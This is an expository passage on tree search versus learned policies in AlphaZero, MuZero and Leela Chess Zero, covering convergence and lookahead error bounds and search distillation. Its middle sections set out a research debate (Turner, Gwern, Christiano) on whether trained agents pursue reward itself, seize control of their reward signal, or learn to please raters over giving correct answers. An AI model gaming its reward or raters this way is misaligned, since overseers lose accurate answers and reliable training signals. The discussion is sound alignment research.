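This theorem assumes finitely many actions, bounded rewards and deterministic transitions. Cömer and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions in 2025, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). Shah and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero's bonus, like theirs, is polynomial rather than logarithmic. However, their analysis does not include a learned prior, which in AlphaGo Zero can delay a good move for a very long time.

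Convergence can be extremely slow even without a misleading prior. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed this with a chain of decisions, at each of which the agent can stop or go on. In a chain of 20, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0. Going on all 20 times gives 1. Each step appears to lower the reward until the last one, so the search keeps returning to the early exits.

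Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in that proof and applied it to AlphaZero's selection score. With equal priors on both actions and c set to 4, their formula gives a lower bound of 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) simulations before the search first reaches the end of the 20-step chain. They print a larger figure, but the formula yields it only with natural logarithms in place of base-2 ones. A full binary tree of that depth has about a million leaves, so an exhaustive search would find the reward easily. The proof assumes that the search revisits finished branches, which a program could avoid in a deterministic game.

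Few real problems are built like this chain. When Kocsis and Szepesvári ran UCT on randomly generated game trees, the number of simulations it needed to find the right move grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. That is about as good as alpha-beta, the classical method of pruning a minimax search. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that worst-case convergence times cannot explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of simulations. Neither UCT's behaviour in the limit nor its worst case is a good predictor of what a search of 800 simulations will do in a particular unvisited state.

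### What each step of lookahead buys

For a search of limited depth, a bound relates the depth to the error at the leaves. The bound applies when the model is exact, the search examines every sequence of h actions, and the value function is within ε of the true optimal value in every state.

A leaf is h steps away, so its value enters the comparison at the root multiplied by γ^h. The rewards along the way are exact. At each level the search takes the highest of several numbers, which cannot increase the largest error among them. Every estimated Q-value at the root is therefore close to the true one:

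$$|\hat Q_h(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le \gamma^h\varepsilon$$

At worst, the search underrates the best action by γ^h·ε and overrates another by the same amount. The action it takes is then up to 2γ^h·ε worse than the best. The agent can lose this much again at every later step, with each loss discounted by a further factor of γ, so the total loss is at most

$$2\gamma^h\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

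For h = 1, this is the bound Singh and Yee proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. For deeper searches, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that searching h steps picks the same action as looking one step ahead with a value function that has already gone through h − 1 rounds of exact lookahead. Each round multiplies the value function's largest error by at most γ.

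With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.90 at depth 1, 0.35 at depth 10 and 0.12 at depth 20. Since no return in the maze exceeds 1, the guarantee at depth 1 rules out very little, and small errors can cause a large loss at that depth. Suppose the mouse is on E, and its value function gives 0.706 for E instead of the correct 0.656, and 0.679 for D instead of 0.729. Looking one step ahead, walking into the wall scores 0.9 × 0.706 = 0.635, and going left to D scores only 0.611, so the mouse walks into the wall for ever and gets no reward. If its value for A is correct, looking two steps ahead makes it go left.

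However, the time a full search takes grows exponentially with depth. With four actions, a full tree has about a million leaves at depth 10 and about a trillion at depth 20. At the 60,000 positions per second that AlphaZero searched in chess, a million leaves would take 17 seconds and a trillion about seven months. A selective search reaches these depths much sooner by leaving out most of the tree, but the bound then no longer applies without modification.

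If there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, a long enough search is optimal however bad the value function is, as Bertsekas (2024) notes in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. Every state has some gap in value between its best action and the next best, and in a deep enough search, discounting makes the leaf errors too small to change which action ranks first. In the maze, the smallest gap is about 0.066, at E. If the mouse's value function is 0 everywhere, ε is 1, and by this argument the search is guaranteed to choose the right move at depth 33 or more. From E, five steps are actually enough, because the search then reaches the cheese.

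The bound can also be pessimistic in other ways. Bertsekas shows that one step of lookahead amounts to a step of Newton's method, which solves equations and converges very fast near the solution. So when the value function is already fairly good, the loss shrinks more than proportionally as the value function's error falls. He credits AlphaZero's strength mainly to the long lookahead during play, and less to training, which fits AlphaGo Zero's much higher rating with search than without it.

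### When the leaves or the model are wrong

Singh and Yee's lookahead bound holds only if the value function's error is at most ε in every state, including unvisited ones. They acknowledge that computing ε directly requires knowing the optimal values. One can compute an upper limit on ε from how much one more round of exact lookahead would change the value function, but this also requires checking every state.

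Designers can measure a value network's error on positions like those in training. A network with an average error of 0.05 on those positions can still be off by 0.5 at a leaf where the position is unfamiliar. AlphaZero's averaging of leaf values reduces the effect of a single such error, but does not help much if the network overrates many similar positions.

A deeper search can compensate for a worse value function. At γ = 0.9, if the value function's error ε doubles, the search must go between six and seven steps deeper to keep the same guarantee, which multiplies the leaves of a four-action tree by about 9,000. If the error is 0.5 instead of 0.05, the search needs 22 more steps and over ten trillion times as many leaves. Tamassia and Böhmer's experiments with altered mazes test how far an ordinary search budget can compensate for such errors.

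The distance to real reward is therefore very important. From E, the mouse can reach the cheese within a short search, so the value function hardly matters. In an unvisited chess opening, nearly all the leaves are network estimates, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the network is on positions of that kind.

An agent can also fail completely at the task while losing little return, as Singh and Yee warn. If the cheese were 50 steps away, its discounted value would be about 0.006. A mouse that never set out would lose only that much, which is well within all the bounds above.

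A learned model adds a further error. Suppose that for any state and action the model puts at most a probability μ on wrong outcomes, and that no return exceeds 1. Write e_h for the largest error in a Q-value after h steps of lookahead, with e₀ = ε. Each step back towards the root discounts the error accumulated so far and adds a new one:

$$e_h = \gamma e_{h-1} + \mu \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_h = \gamma^h\varepsilon + \mu\,\frac{1-\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}$$

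The loss is at most 2e_h/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 as before, the bounds are:

| Steps of lookahead | Leaves with four actions | Exact model | Model wrong 0.1% of the time | Model wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 10 | about a million | 0.35 | 0.48 | 1.65 |
| 20 | about a trillion | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.88 |

In the last column, the bound is useless at every depth because returns cannot exceed 1, and searching deeper loosens it further. Deeper search improves the bound only if μ is below ε(1−γ), which is 0.5% here. Even then, the bound never falls below 2μ/(1−γ)², which is 0.20 for a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time. AlphaZero has no model error because it uses the rules of the game, but MuZero does because it learns its model.

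Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, derived a similar trade-off for robots that plan with a learned model. Their bound has a value-error term that shrinks with depth and a model-error term that lookahead introduces. It also has a term for the search's failure to find the best sequence of actions, which matters for any search that does not examine the full tree. They expected lookahead to help when the value function is worse than the model, as it often is when data are scarce. In their experiments, lookahead greatly reduced the data needed.

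Bertsekas adds that lookahead copes well with changes in the system if the agent keeps re-estimating its model and searches with the new one. An agent that has just reached an unfamiliar state has had no chance to update its model for that state. Its model and value function usually come from the same past experience, so both may be wrong there.

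## The view that the trained network sets the goal even during search

Alex Turner thinks that AlphaZero's trained network does more than store search results. In his view, what the network learned in training determines what the whole system pursues, and search makes the system better at pursuing it. He first made the underlying argument about agents that do not search, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

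### What reward does to a network

The policy-gradient rule multiplies a change to the weights by the return R, so a run with a high return strengthens whatever computations produced its actions. The network does not have to receive R as an input or predict it. Turner argues that reward shapes a network in this way, and that the resulting network may pursue something other than reward.

Turner's example is an AI that a person trains to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as those for recognising and grabbing trash. Suppose the AI later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. But whether it does so the first time depends on its current network, and training has so far strengthened computations about trash. Turner sees no reason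 why such a network would lead the AI to press the button.

He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. To test the mouse in the maze with the faulty switch on E, we could also break the sensor under F, so that eating the cheese gives no signal. A reward optimiser would then go to E. A high score in ordinary runs would not show whether the mouse is a reward optimiser, because a mouse that pursues cheese and a mouse that pursues the signal behave alike when the two coincide. The definition covers only choices, so an agent could meet it without any search or internal representation of reward.

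### Would training produce a reward optimiser?

The convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning seem to imply that it would, since they show that training converges to the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that they assume the agent tries everything. His example is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. If you tried everything, you would try the drug, and its value would spread back from state to state until it reached you at home and you set off to get it. People can avoid this by never trying the drug. An AI in the real world cannot try every action, because some of them would destroy it, so the guarantees do not apply. Similarly, if a closed door keeps the mouse away from the switch on E, the mouse's training contains no example of reward without cheese.

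Selecting networks for high reward need not produce networks that aim at reward, even though one might expect those to do best. Turner points out that evolution selected for spreading genes and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as much as getting reward.

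The strength of that reply depends on how consistently reward accompanied the task during training. If the agent finds a way to get reward without doing the task in some training runs, the update rule will reinforce it. Critics of the essay have also argued that if a reward-seeking network would get a lower training loss than the alternatives, that is a reason to expect gradient descent to find it.

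Turner also expects a capable agent to resist becoming a reward optimiser. An agent that pursues tidy rooms could foresee that pressing the button would change its aims and leave the rooms untidy, so it would avoid pressing it. This argument applies only if the agent acquired some other aim first.

Turner holds these views tentatively. He expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward, as many people do. In 2025 he acknowledged overlooking the fact that language models can already reason about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training may well strengthen that reasoning. He now thinks the question is an empirical one, and researchers have begun to run experiments on it.

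### From policy networks to AlphaZero

In September 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and PPO is a refinement that developers have widely used to train language models.

The note seems to exempt AlphaZero, and Gwern read Turner that way for a while. When Gwern asked in what sense a tree search does not optimise reward, Turner answered that it does optimise reward, and that his essay was about something else. Turner later explained that his answer covered only searches that score their leaves with reward itself. His essay analysed model-free methods, but he thinks its lesson extends to AlphaZero.

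Turner treats AIXI as the clear case of reward optimisation. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. He agrees that it would seize control of its reward signal if it could. But AIXI is incomputable, and Turner doubts that real systems become more like it as they improve.

AlphaZero is different because a learned evaluator scores most of its leaves. The evaluator was trained on the results of games, but this doesn't ensure that it outputs the chance of winning in every position. It may have learned to score something that correlated with winning during training, such as capturing pieces, or something stranger. Because the search finds moves that lead to high outputs, the whole system could pursue that correlate more effectively than the network alone.

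Turner's definition of a reward optimiser cannot settle this case. In chess, AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game, so winning and getting reward always coincide. However, the evaluator's output can differ from the true result, and the argument with Gwern is about which of the two AlphaZero maximises.

### Where Gwern and Turner part

Gwern argues that enough search removes the network's errors. To conclude from this that AlphaZero optimises reward, one must also assume that a system optimises whatever it converges on as its search grows. Turner does not dispute the convergence in his replies, but he rejects that assumption. He looks instead at where most of the system's "optimization power" comes from as it actually runs. He would call reward the target if that power came from searching on true reward, but he thinks that in AlphaZero it comes mostly from the network, which plays very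 well without search. In a separate exchange, Gwern argued about what networks trained on the board game Othello learn in the limit, and Turner asked whether the argument was meant to apply to systems people will build.

Gwern's second argument does not depend on unlimited search. He argues that the evaluator's estimates are learned from reward, so even the learned part of the system directs it towards reward. In his essay, Turner disputes this inference because a network shaped by reward may still pursue something else.

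Neither criterion works well. In the limit of unlimited search, AlphaZero would play perfectly even if its network had random weights or had been trained to lose, provided the prior gave every move some probability. Gwern's premise therefore implies that a program with a network trained to lose optimises winning, although with 800 simulations it would probably lose most of its games.

MuZero raises another problem for the limit. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that its search converges on the optimal policy, or on the minimax value in two-player games. But MuZero searches inside its learned model, so unlimited search would find the best line in that model, which may not be the best line in the game. Gwern's criterion therefore gives different results for AlphaZero and MuZero.

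"Optimization power" is no easier to apply, because nobody has said how to measure it. Turner suggests the key factor is probably the fraction of computation that comes from search at run time. By that measure, AlphaZero's computation is nearly all search, since it evaluates up to 800 positions where a policy network needs a single pass, but each of those evaluations is also a pass through the network.

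We could use playing strength instead. AlphaGo Zero's network was strong by itself and search added over 2,000 rating points, so each side could cite the result. But much of the search's quality comes from the network that guides it, as the Hex experiments showed, and there is no principled way to separate their contributions.

### How much search changes the move?

We can replace both criteria with the number of simulations the program needs before it plays the move that is better under the true reward, in a state where the evaluator favours a different move. Gwern's description predicts the move if this number is well below the search budget, and Turner's does if it is above the budget. The number can differ from state to state, even for the same program.

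A rough formula shows what the number depends on. Suppose the evaluator favours move A, but move B wins by force. Until m simulations have gone through B and reached the win, B's average value is lower than A's by Δ. Nearly all the early simulations go through A, so A's exploration bonus is tiny, and the search returns to B whenever B's bonus makes up the gap:

$$c\,P(B)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n(B)} \approx \Delta$$

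Setting n(B) to m and solving for N gives

$$N \approx \left(\frac{m\,\Delta}{c\,P(B)}\right)^2$$

With c = 1 and a gap of 0.7, this gives:

| Simulations through B needed to reach the win | Total if the prior on B is 0.5 | Total if the prior on B is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 200 | about 20,000 |
| 100 | about 20,000 | about 2 million |
| 1,000 | about 2 million | about 200 million |

A win that is ten times harder to reach takes a hundred times as many simulations. The program plays the most visited move, so B must then overtake A's visit count, which roughly doubles the total number of simulations. At AlphaZero's match speed, 20,000 simulations take a third of a second and 200 million take nearly an hour.

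The formula overstates the longest waits, because c grows with the number of visits in the actual programs. With the constants that Schrittwieser and colleagues give for MuZero, a wait of two million simulations falls to about 160,000.

### A game about to end

If move B gives immediate checkmate, AlphaZero needs to visit it only once, because the rules supply the score. Only a low prior on B, or a high estimate for some other move, can delay that visit. Gwern's account fits AlphaZero well in these positions, even when they are unlike any in training.

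MuZero's search uses the network's value estimates even after the game is over. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined what happens when the search runs past the end of a board game, which it does more often close to the end and with larger trees. Across 500 games from recent training, the estimates stayed accurate for up to ten steps beyond the end, so they were a good substitute for the true result in games like those MuZero had trained on. If the estimates were wrong for an unfamiliar ending, running more simulations would only add more estimates, because the search never receives the true result.

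### A middlegame

In most middlegames, few simulations reach the end of the game, so the search mainly replaces the network's estimate of the current position with its estimates of later positions. This helps when the network's estimate is inaccurate for the current position but accurate for the later ones.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured how quickly this happens in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the network's inner layers favoured the right first move but its final output did not. The positions had most likely never occurred in training. They then ran the full program with different search budgets, measured in nodes (positions in the search tree).

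| Search budget (nodes) | Puzzles with the right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

Eight nodes were enough for more than half the puzzles, but this supports Gwern less clearly than it first appears to, because in 97% of them the value network already rated the position after the right move above the position after the policy network's chosen move. The error was in the prior, so the search only had to look one move ahead and use a learned value that was correct. It need not have used the true result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues also kept only puzzles in which the policy network favoured the right continuation once it was given the first move, which makes them easier for a search to solve.

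In the other 3%, about 260 puzzles, the value network ranked the two moves the wrong way round, which makes them closer to the cases Turner has in mind. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search with the settings used in training, which stopped it after a median of 861 visits. It failed to favour the right move in only 49 of all the puzzles, so it must have overcome the value network's initial ranking in at least 200. This is good evidence that search with an ordinary budget can correct shallow errors in the evaluator. In most of the 49 failures, the value network rated the position after the winning move as lost, and the search followed that rating, as Turner would predict.

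Some errors persist even in very large searches. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes one position in which Leela's prior gave a losing move a probability of 50.4%, but its value network rated the winning move correctly, and the search found that move after a few nodes. In another position, Leela had not found the winning sequence after searching more than a million nodes.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed endgame with a forced mate in 15 moves. White has to give up material on the way, so the position looks lost until the mate is visible. After 60 million nodes, Leela still gave the winning first move a 4.9% chance of success and ranked another move higher. Only 7.4% of the nodes, or about 4.4 million, followed the winning move. When Maharaj and colleagues played that move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million nodes. The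 original search may therefore have been fairly close to finding the mate, but searching 60 million nodes takes about 17 minutes at AlphaZero's match speed.

An evaluator that has learned to rely on something that correlated with winning in the past can be even harder to correct. Suppose it has learned to favour the side with more pieces, and the game reaches a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. The evaluator scores every leaf as a win for the stronger side, whether it is ten moves ahead or thirty. If the stronger side avoids repeating positions, the rules produce a draw only after each player has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Even with two options per turn, a full tree of that depth has about 10³⁰ paths. Gwern is right that unlimited search would find the draw, but with any realistic amount of computation the program would keep playing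 as if it were winning.

### An open-ended task

Many tasks have no exact simulator and no final position that a rule can score. A commenter on Turner's essay gives the example of an AI considering a promising but vague idea for a new microscope. It is hard to see how anyone could write a reward function that scores such an idea, but a learned value function can easily give it a number.

The AI can imagine building the microscope in more and more detail, but a learned model predicts each step and a learned evaluator scores the outcome. If the evaluator is wrong about the idea, there may be no finite number of simulations that would correct the choice. Gwern's convergence argument still applies, but the search converges on the best plan according to the learned model and evaluator.

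The AI may still be able to check the results of some parts of such a task. For example, if it can accurately simulate the optics of a proposed lens, the search can correct a bad estimate of how sharp the image will be. For the other parts, the AI has to build something and observe the result. It then receives true reward, but only after it has acted in a state where it had to rely on learned estimates alone.

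## The view that a trained policy can do without search

If a learned network supplies most of the numbers that a search compares, a better network might supply the right action directly. On this view, search lets a program reach a given strength with less training, but a policy with enough training would do just as well in one pass, including in states it had never visited.

### Distilling a search into a network

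In Hex, the network of Anthony and colleagues matched the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried the same in chess, training a network on the output of Stockfish's search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds of search for each. This gave 15.3 billion estimates and used about 24 years of processor time. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the board and the move. The largest version had 270 million weights. To play, it makes a prediction for each legal move and picks the move with the highest one, without generating any later position.

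They entered it in a tournament against other programs, some with search and some without, and also set all of them 10,000 puzzles.

| Program | How it chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Highest prediction | 2299 | 95.4% |
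| Stockfish | 50 ms of search per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The new network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. It was still about 400 Elo points below its teacher, so it would score roughly 9% in games between them.

In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games that programs would continue, because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, or because the two sets of ratings are not comparable. The network also had a little help from search in these games. In winning positions it tended to switch between plans without finishing the game, so Stockfish chose among its five best moves when all five had predicted winning chances above 99% and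 Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, distilled Leela's searches instead of Stockfish's. Their network, the Chessformer, learned from 500 million games that Leela played against itself, searching about 600 nodes per move. Its design reflects how chess pieces move, so information can pass between opposite ends of a diagonal as easily as between neighbouring squares. It reached a rating of 2347 by playing the move it ranked highest after a single pass, using about a thirtieth of the computation that Ruoss and colleagues' network needs.

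*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that reached a rating of 2374 in a single pass. It reached 2466 with a search one move deep, in which it tried each legal move and chose the resulting position it rated best. That is about the rating of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, for roughly a fifth of the computation. The two ratings come from different tournaments and are only roughly comparable, but they are good evidence that better training and design can replace nearly all of a 400-simulation search.

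A network can also recognise what a search would take far too long to find. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion nodes, Stockfish still rated the position as an easy win for itself. The Chessformer put 92.8% of its probability on the only move that draws and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Unlike the evaluator in the earlier fortress example, which had learned to count pieces, the Chessformer had learned something better, presumably because fortresses came up often enough in its training games.

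Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve the Chessformer beyond its teacher. They point out that a search's visit counts are an imperfect target for a player that will not search. Such a player also reaches positions that a searching player would have avoided, so it faces a distribution shift even in ordinary games. They therefore trained the network for 2,000 more steps on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo points and scored 52% against the original over 1,000 games. They warn that choosing the best of many settings exaggerates the gain. Either the mismatch does little harm in ordinary chess, or a short training run does not repair it.

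Programs that search still play better than policy networks alone, because a better network also improves the search. Monroe and colleagues put the Chessformer back into Leela, where it added over 100 rating points to the full program, and Leela later won tournaments ahead of Stockfish. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that even a search one move deep still beats policy networks alone, as it did at the time of AlphaZero.

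### The price of removing the search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training it takes to replace search in the game Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then gave the agents for the largest board searches of 1 to 512 nodes and looked for combinations of training and search that played equally well. Ten times as much training let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation at test time, down to a search of a single node, where the network plays alone.

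Multiplying the training by 10 divides the search needed by about 15, or 10^1.18, so multiplying the training by k divides the search needed by about k^1.18. One of Jones's agents trained with 64-node searches, at about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per node, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed the data. A move takes about 264 million operations with the full search and 4 million without it. To do without the search, the agent would need about 34 times as much training, since 34^1.18 is about 64.

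Whether that is worth paying for depends on how many moves the agent will make. Generating the training games is by far the largest cost of training, as Monroe and colleagues note, so we can treat the original training run as M moves with a 64-node search each. If the agent then makes n moves in use, with a search of b nodes, the total cost in units of the original training run is

$$k + \frac{n}{M}\cdot\frac{b}{64}$$

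| Nodes per move in use | Training needed | Total cost if n = M | Total cost if n = 100M | Total cost if n = 10,000M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 101 | 10,001 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 18 | 1,256 |
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 36 | 191 |

An agent that will make only as many moves in use as it made in training should keep its search. If it will make a hundred times as many, a small search uses the least total compute, and at ten thousand times as many, the network alone does. Removing the last few nodes of search takes the most compute. If training took 10 million moves, for example, the network alone would use less total compute than the 64-node search after about 340 million moves in use, but less than the 8-node search only after about 2.6 billion.

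This calculation assumes that the network stays the same size, since a larger one would need more compute per pass. It also uses a rate for trading search against training that was measured in a small game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but it relies on Jones for the trade between training and search. If the same rate held in chess, replacing a search of 400 simulations would take roughly 160 times as much training.

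Jones explains the trade-off between training and search by pointing out that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network over the whole distribution of positions. This makes it surprising that training improves play so much for the compute it uses. It also suggests that the trade-off might not hold in positions unlike those in the distribution, because training improves play mainly in the kinds of position it covers, whereas a search works on whatever position the agent is in.

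### Does training select for pursuing reward?

A network might fill that gap if it had learned to work out which action brings reward, instead of only learning which actions had brought it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects training to push in that direction. In a comment on Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent favours policies that get more reward, so over time it should select those that choose actions for the reward they expect.

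An agent can choose actions by comparing their predicted outcomes without running a search. Ruoss and colleagues designed their program to compare every legal move by the chance of winning that a network predicts for it. Christiano expects this kind of comparison to emerge in networks that nobody designed to make it.

Turner's main reply is that an agent will not try everything, so it may never discover that it can get reward without doing the task. Christiano answers that the agent does not need to discover anything unusual, because reward and task performance will differ in ordinary training unless the designers take extraordinary care. Suppose human raters score an AI's answers and prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one in 3% of cases. A network that always answers correctly gets their approval 97% of the time, while one that predicts what they will prefer could get it every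 time. Training therefore keeps pushing the network towards predicting the raters.

In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden finds Turner's conclusion plausible if reward matches the task almost perfectly except in rare cases of tampering, and less plausible if there are always small differences to exploit. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replies that training does not necessarily favour the policy with slightly more reward, because regularisation penalises some networks more than others and can favour a policy that earns slightly less. He also thinks the order of events matters. If reward matches the task in the first examples, the agent may come to want the task and then resist changing, as Turner expects.

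The two sides also disagree about what an agent with a model would do. Turner imagines an agent that seeks raspberries and stays out of a maze containing a far more rewarding blueberry so that its aims don't change. Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to predict the change could also predict the reward, and he bets that EfficientZero, a successor of MuZero that learns from less data, would go for the blueberry. If he is right, this would support the view that agents that use search pursue reward, but it would be weak evidence about a policy network that does not separately predict reward.

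Christiano's argument is most convincing for systems that learn from imperfect feedback and already know a lot about where that feedback comes from. The chess results cannot support it, because reward and winning always coincide in chess. Even a network that aims at reward has to rely on its predictions in an unvisited state. If someone adds the faulty switch to E after training, a mouse that wants the signal will go there only if it can tell that the switch produces it. The mouse must also work out the route, possibly within a single pass.

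### Why equal ratings are not enough

Suppose Jones's exchange rate held everywhere, and a network alone had the same rating as a weaker network with search. To conclude that search is only a convenience, we would have to assume that the two are also equally strong in unvisited states. Ratings partly support this assumption, because most positions after the opening are new. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles were in the training data. But the puzzles and the training positions came from the same website and the same kind of game, so a good score shows that the network generalises to new positions of a familiar kind.

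A rating also weights each kind of position by how often it comes up. Suppose one kind occurs in one game in 50, and in those games the searching agent scores half the points while the network loses every time. If the two agents are otherwise equal, the network's total score falls from 50% to 49%, a difference of about seven Elo points. Miłosz and colleagues' ratings have a margin of error of about eight points, so their tournament would not reveal this failure. If the network were slightly better than the searching agent elsewhere, for example because it recognised fortresses, the two ratings could be equal even if they were perfectly precise.

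Miłosz and colleagues found that training the Chessformer on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by about 260 Elo points. The original network is strong in ordinary games, but it does much worse as a forced win gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate.

| Moves to mate | Puzzles solved |
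|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The decline is only partly due to longer puzzles offering more chances to go wrong. If the position after a correct first move is about as hard as a typical puzzle one move shorter, we can estimate how often the network finds the first move by dividing each figure by the one above it. This gives about 94% when mate is three moves away, 83% at four and 75% at five. A long enough search would reach checkmate in these positions and use the true result.

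To test the assumption directly, an experimenter would need two agents that are equally strong in ordinary games, one that relies on training and one that relies on search. Hex on a small board would suit this, because Jones's method produces such pairs and programs exist that play it perfectly. The experimenter would freeze both agents, start them from boards that self-play would almost never produce, for example with some stones placed at random, and count how often each turns a winning position into a losing one. The experimenter would need to choose the boards without looking at either agent's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues, for instance, used only puzzles that Leela's policy network had got wrong, so search could not do worse than the network.

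*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a searchless network on unfamiliar positions. A full comparison would also need a searching agent, equally strong on ordinary positions, tested on the same unfamiliar ones. If the two performed equally well even as the positions became less familiar, search would be only a convenience. If the searching agent did better, the experimenter could add the same search to the searchless network to see whether search corrects its mistakes or whether the difference lies in what the two networks learned.

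## Whether a network can hold the right action for every state

A network that is too small to represent the best policy cannot learn it, however long it trains. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) constructs a world with very simple rules whose best policy is too intricate for any network of ordinary shape and moderate size to represent. In the same world, a much smaller network can act perfectly with the help of a short search.

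### A world made of binary digits

The state is a number s, at least 0 and less than 1, and the agent has two actions:

$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s,1) = 2s + 2^{-H} \bmod 1$$

Here "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, and H is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), beyond which discounting makes rewards small. The graph of the rule for action 0 consists of two straight lines, and the graph for action 1 consists of three. The agent receives a reward of 1 when s is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. Each use of action 1 also reduces the reward by 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H).

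The dynamics are easier to follow with s written in binary. Doubling s moves every digit one place to the left and drops the first. The reward is the first digit. Action 1 also adds 1 to the digit that has just arrived in place H, so the agent can turn one 0 into a 1 at each step. It collects the reward H steps later, when that digit reaches the front.

When H = 4, γ is 0.75 and the fee is about 0.21. A reward of 1 four steps from now is worth about 0.32, so turning the fifth digit of s from 0 to 1 gains about 0.11 after the fee. If that digit is already 1, adding to it leaves a 0 and carries a 1 to the left. At best this brings a reward forward by one step, which is worth about 0.11, less than the fee. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 exactly when the fifth digit is 0.

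| Step | State in binary | Fifth digit | Best action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01100101 | 0 | 1 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.1101101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.101101 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.01111 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After step 4 the state begins 0.1111, and the agent collects a 1 at every step from then on, minus any fees.

The fifth digit changes every 1/32, so the best action alternates over 32 equal intervals. In general there are 2^(H+1) intervals. With H = 20 there are 2,097,152 intervals, each less than half a millionth wide, although each action's rule still has at most three lines.

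A network of rectified linear units computes a piecewise linear function. With one hidden layer of d units and a single number as input, the function has at most d + 1 pieces, so representing the best policy exactly at H = 20 takes about two million units. Dong and colleagues proved that even a piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. If the number of layers is fixed and the width grows only polynomially with H, the network can't reach 92% once H is large enough.

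The proof uses intervals of width 2^(−H). A policy with few pieces takes a single action across most of these intervals, and that action is wrong in half of each one. The agent cannot avoid the states where it acts wrongly, because under such a policy the states stay spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The constants in the proof hold for H above 500, but the loss is already visible at H = 20, where an agent that always takes action 0 earns 10 on average from a random start and the best policy earns about 13.2. An undersized network can therefore lose about a quarter of the return here.

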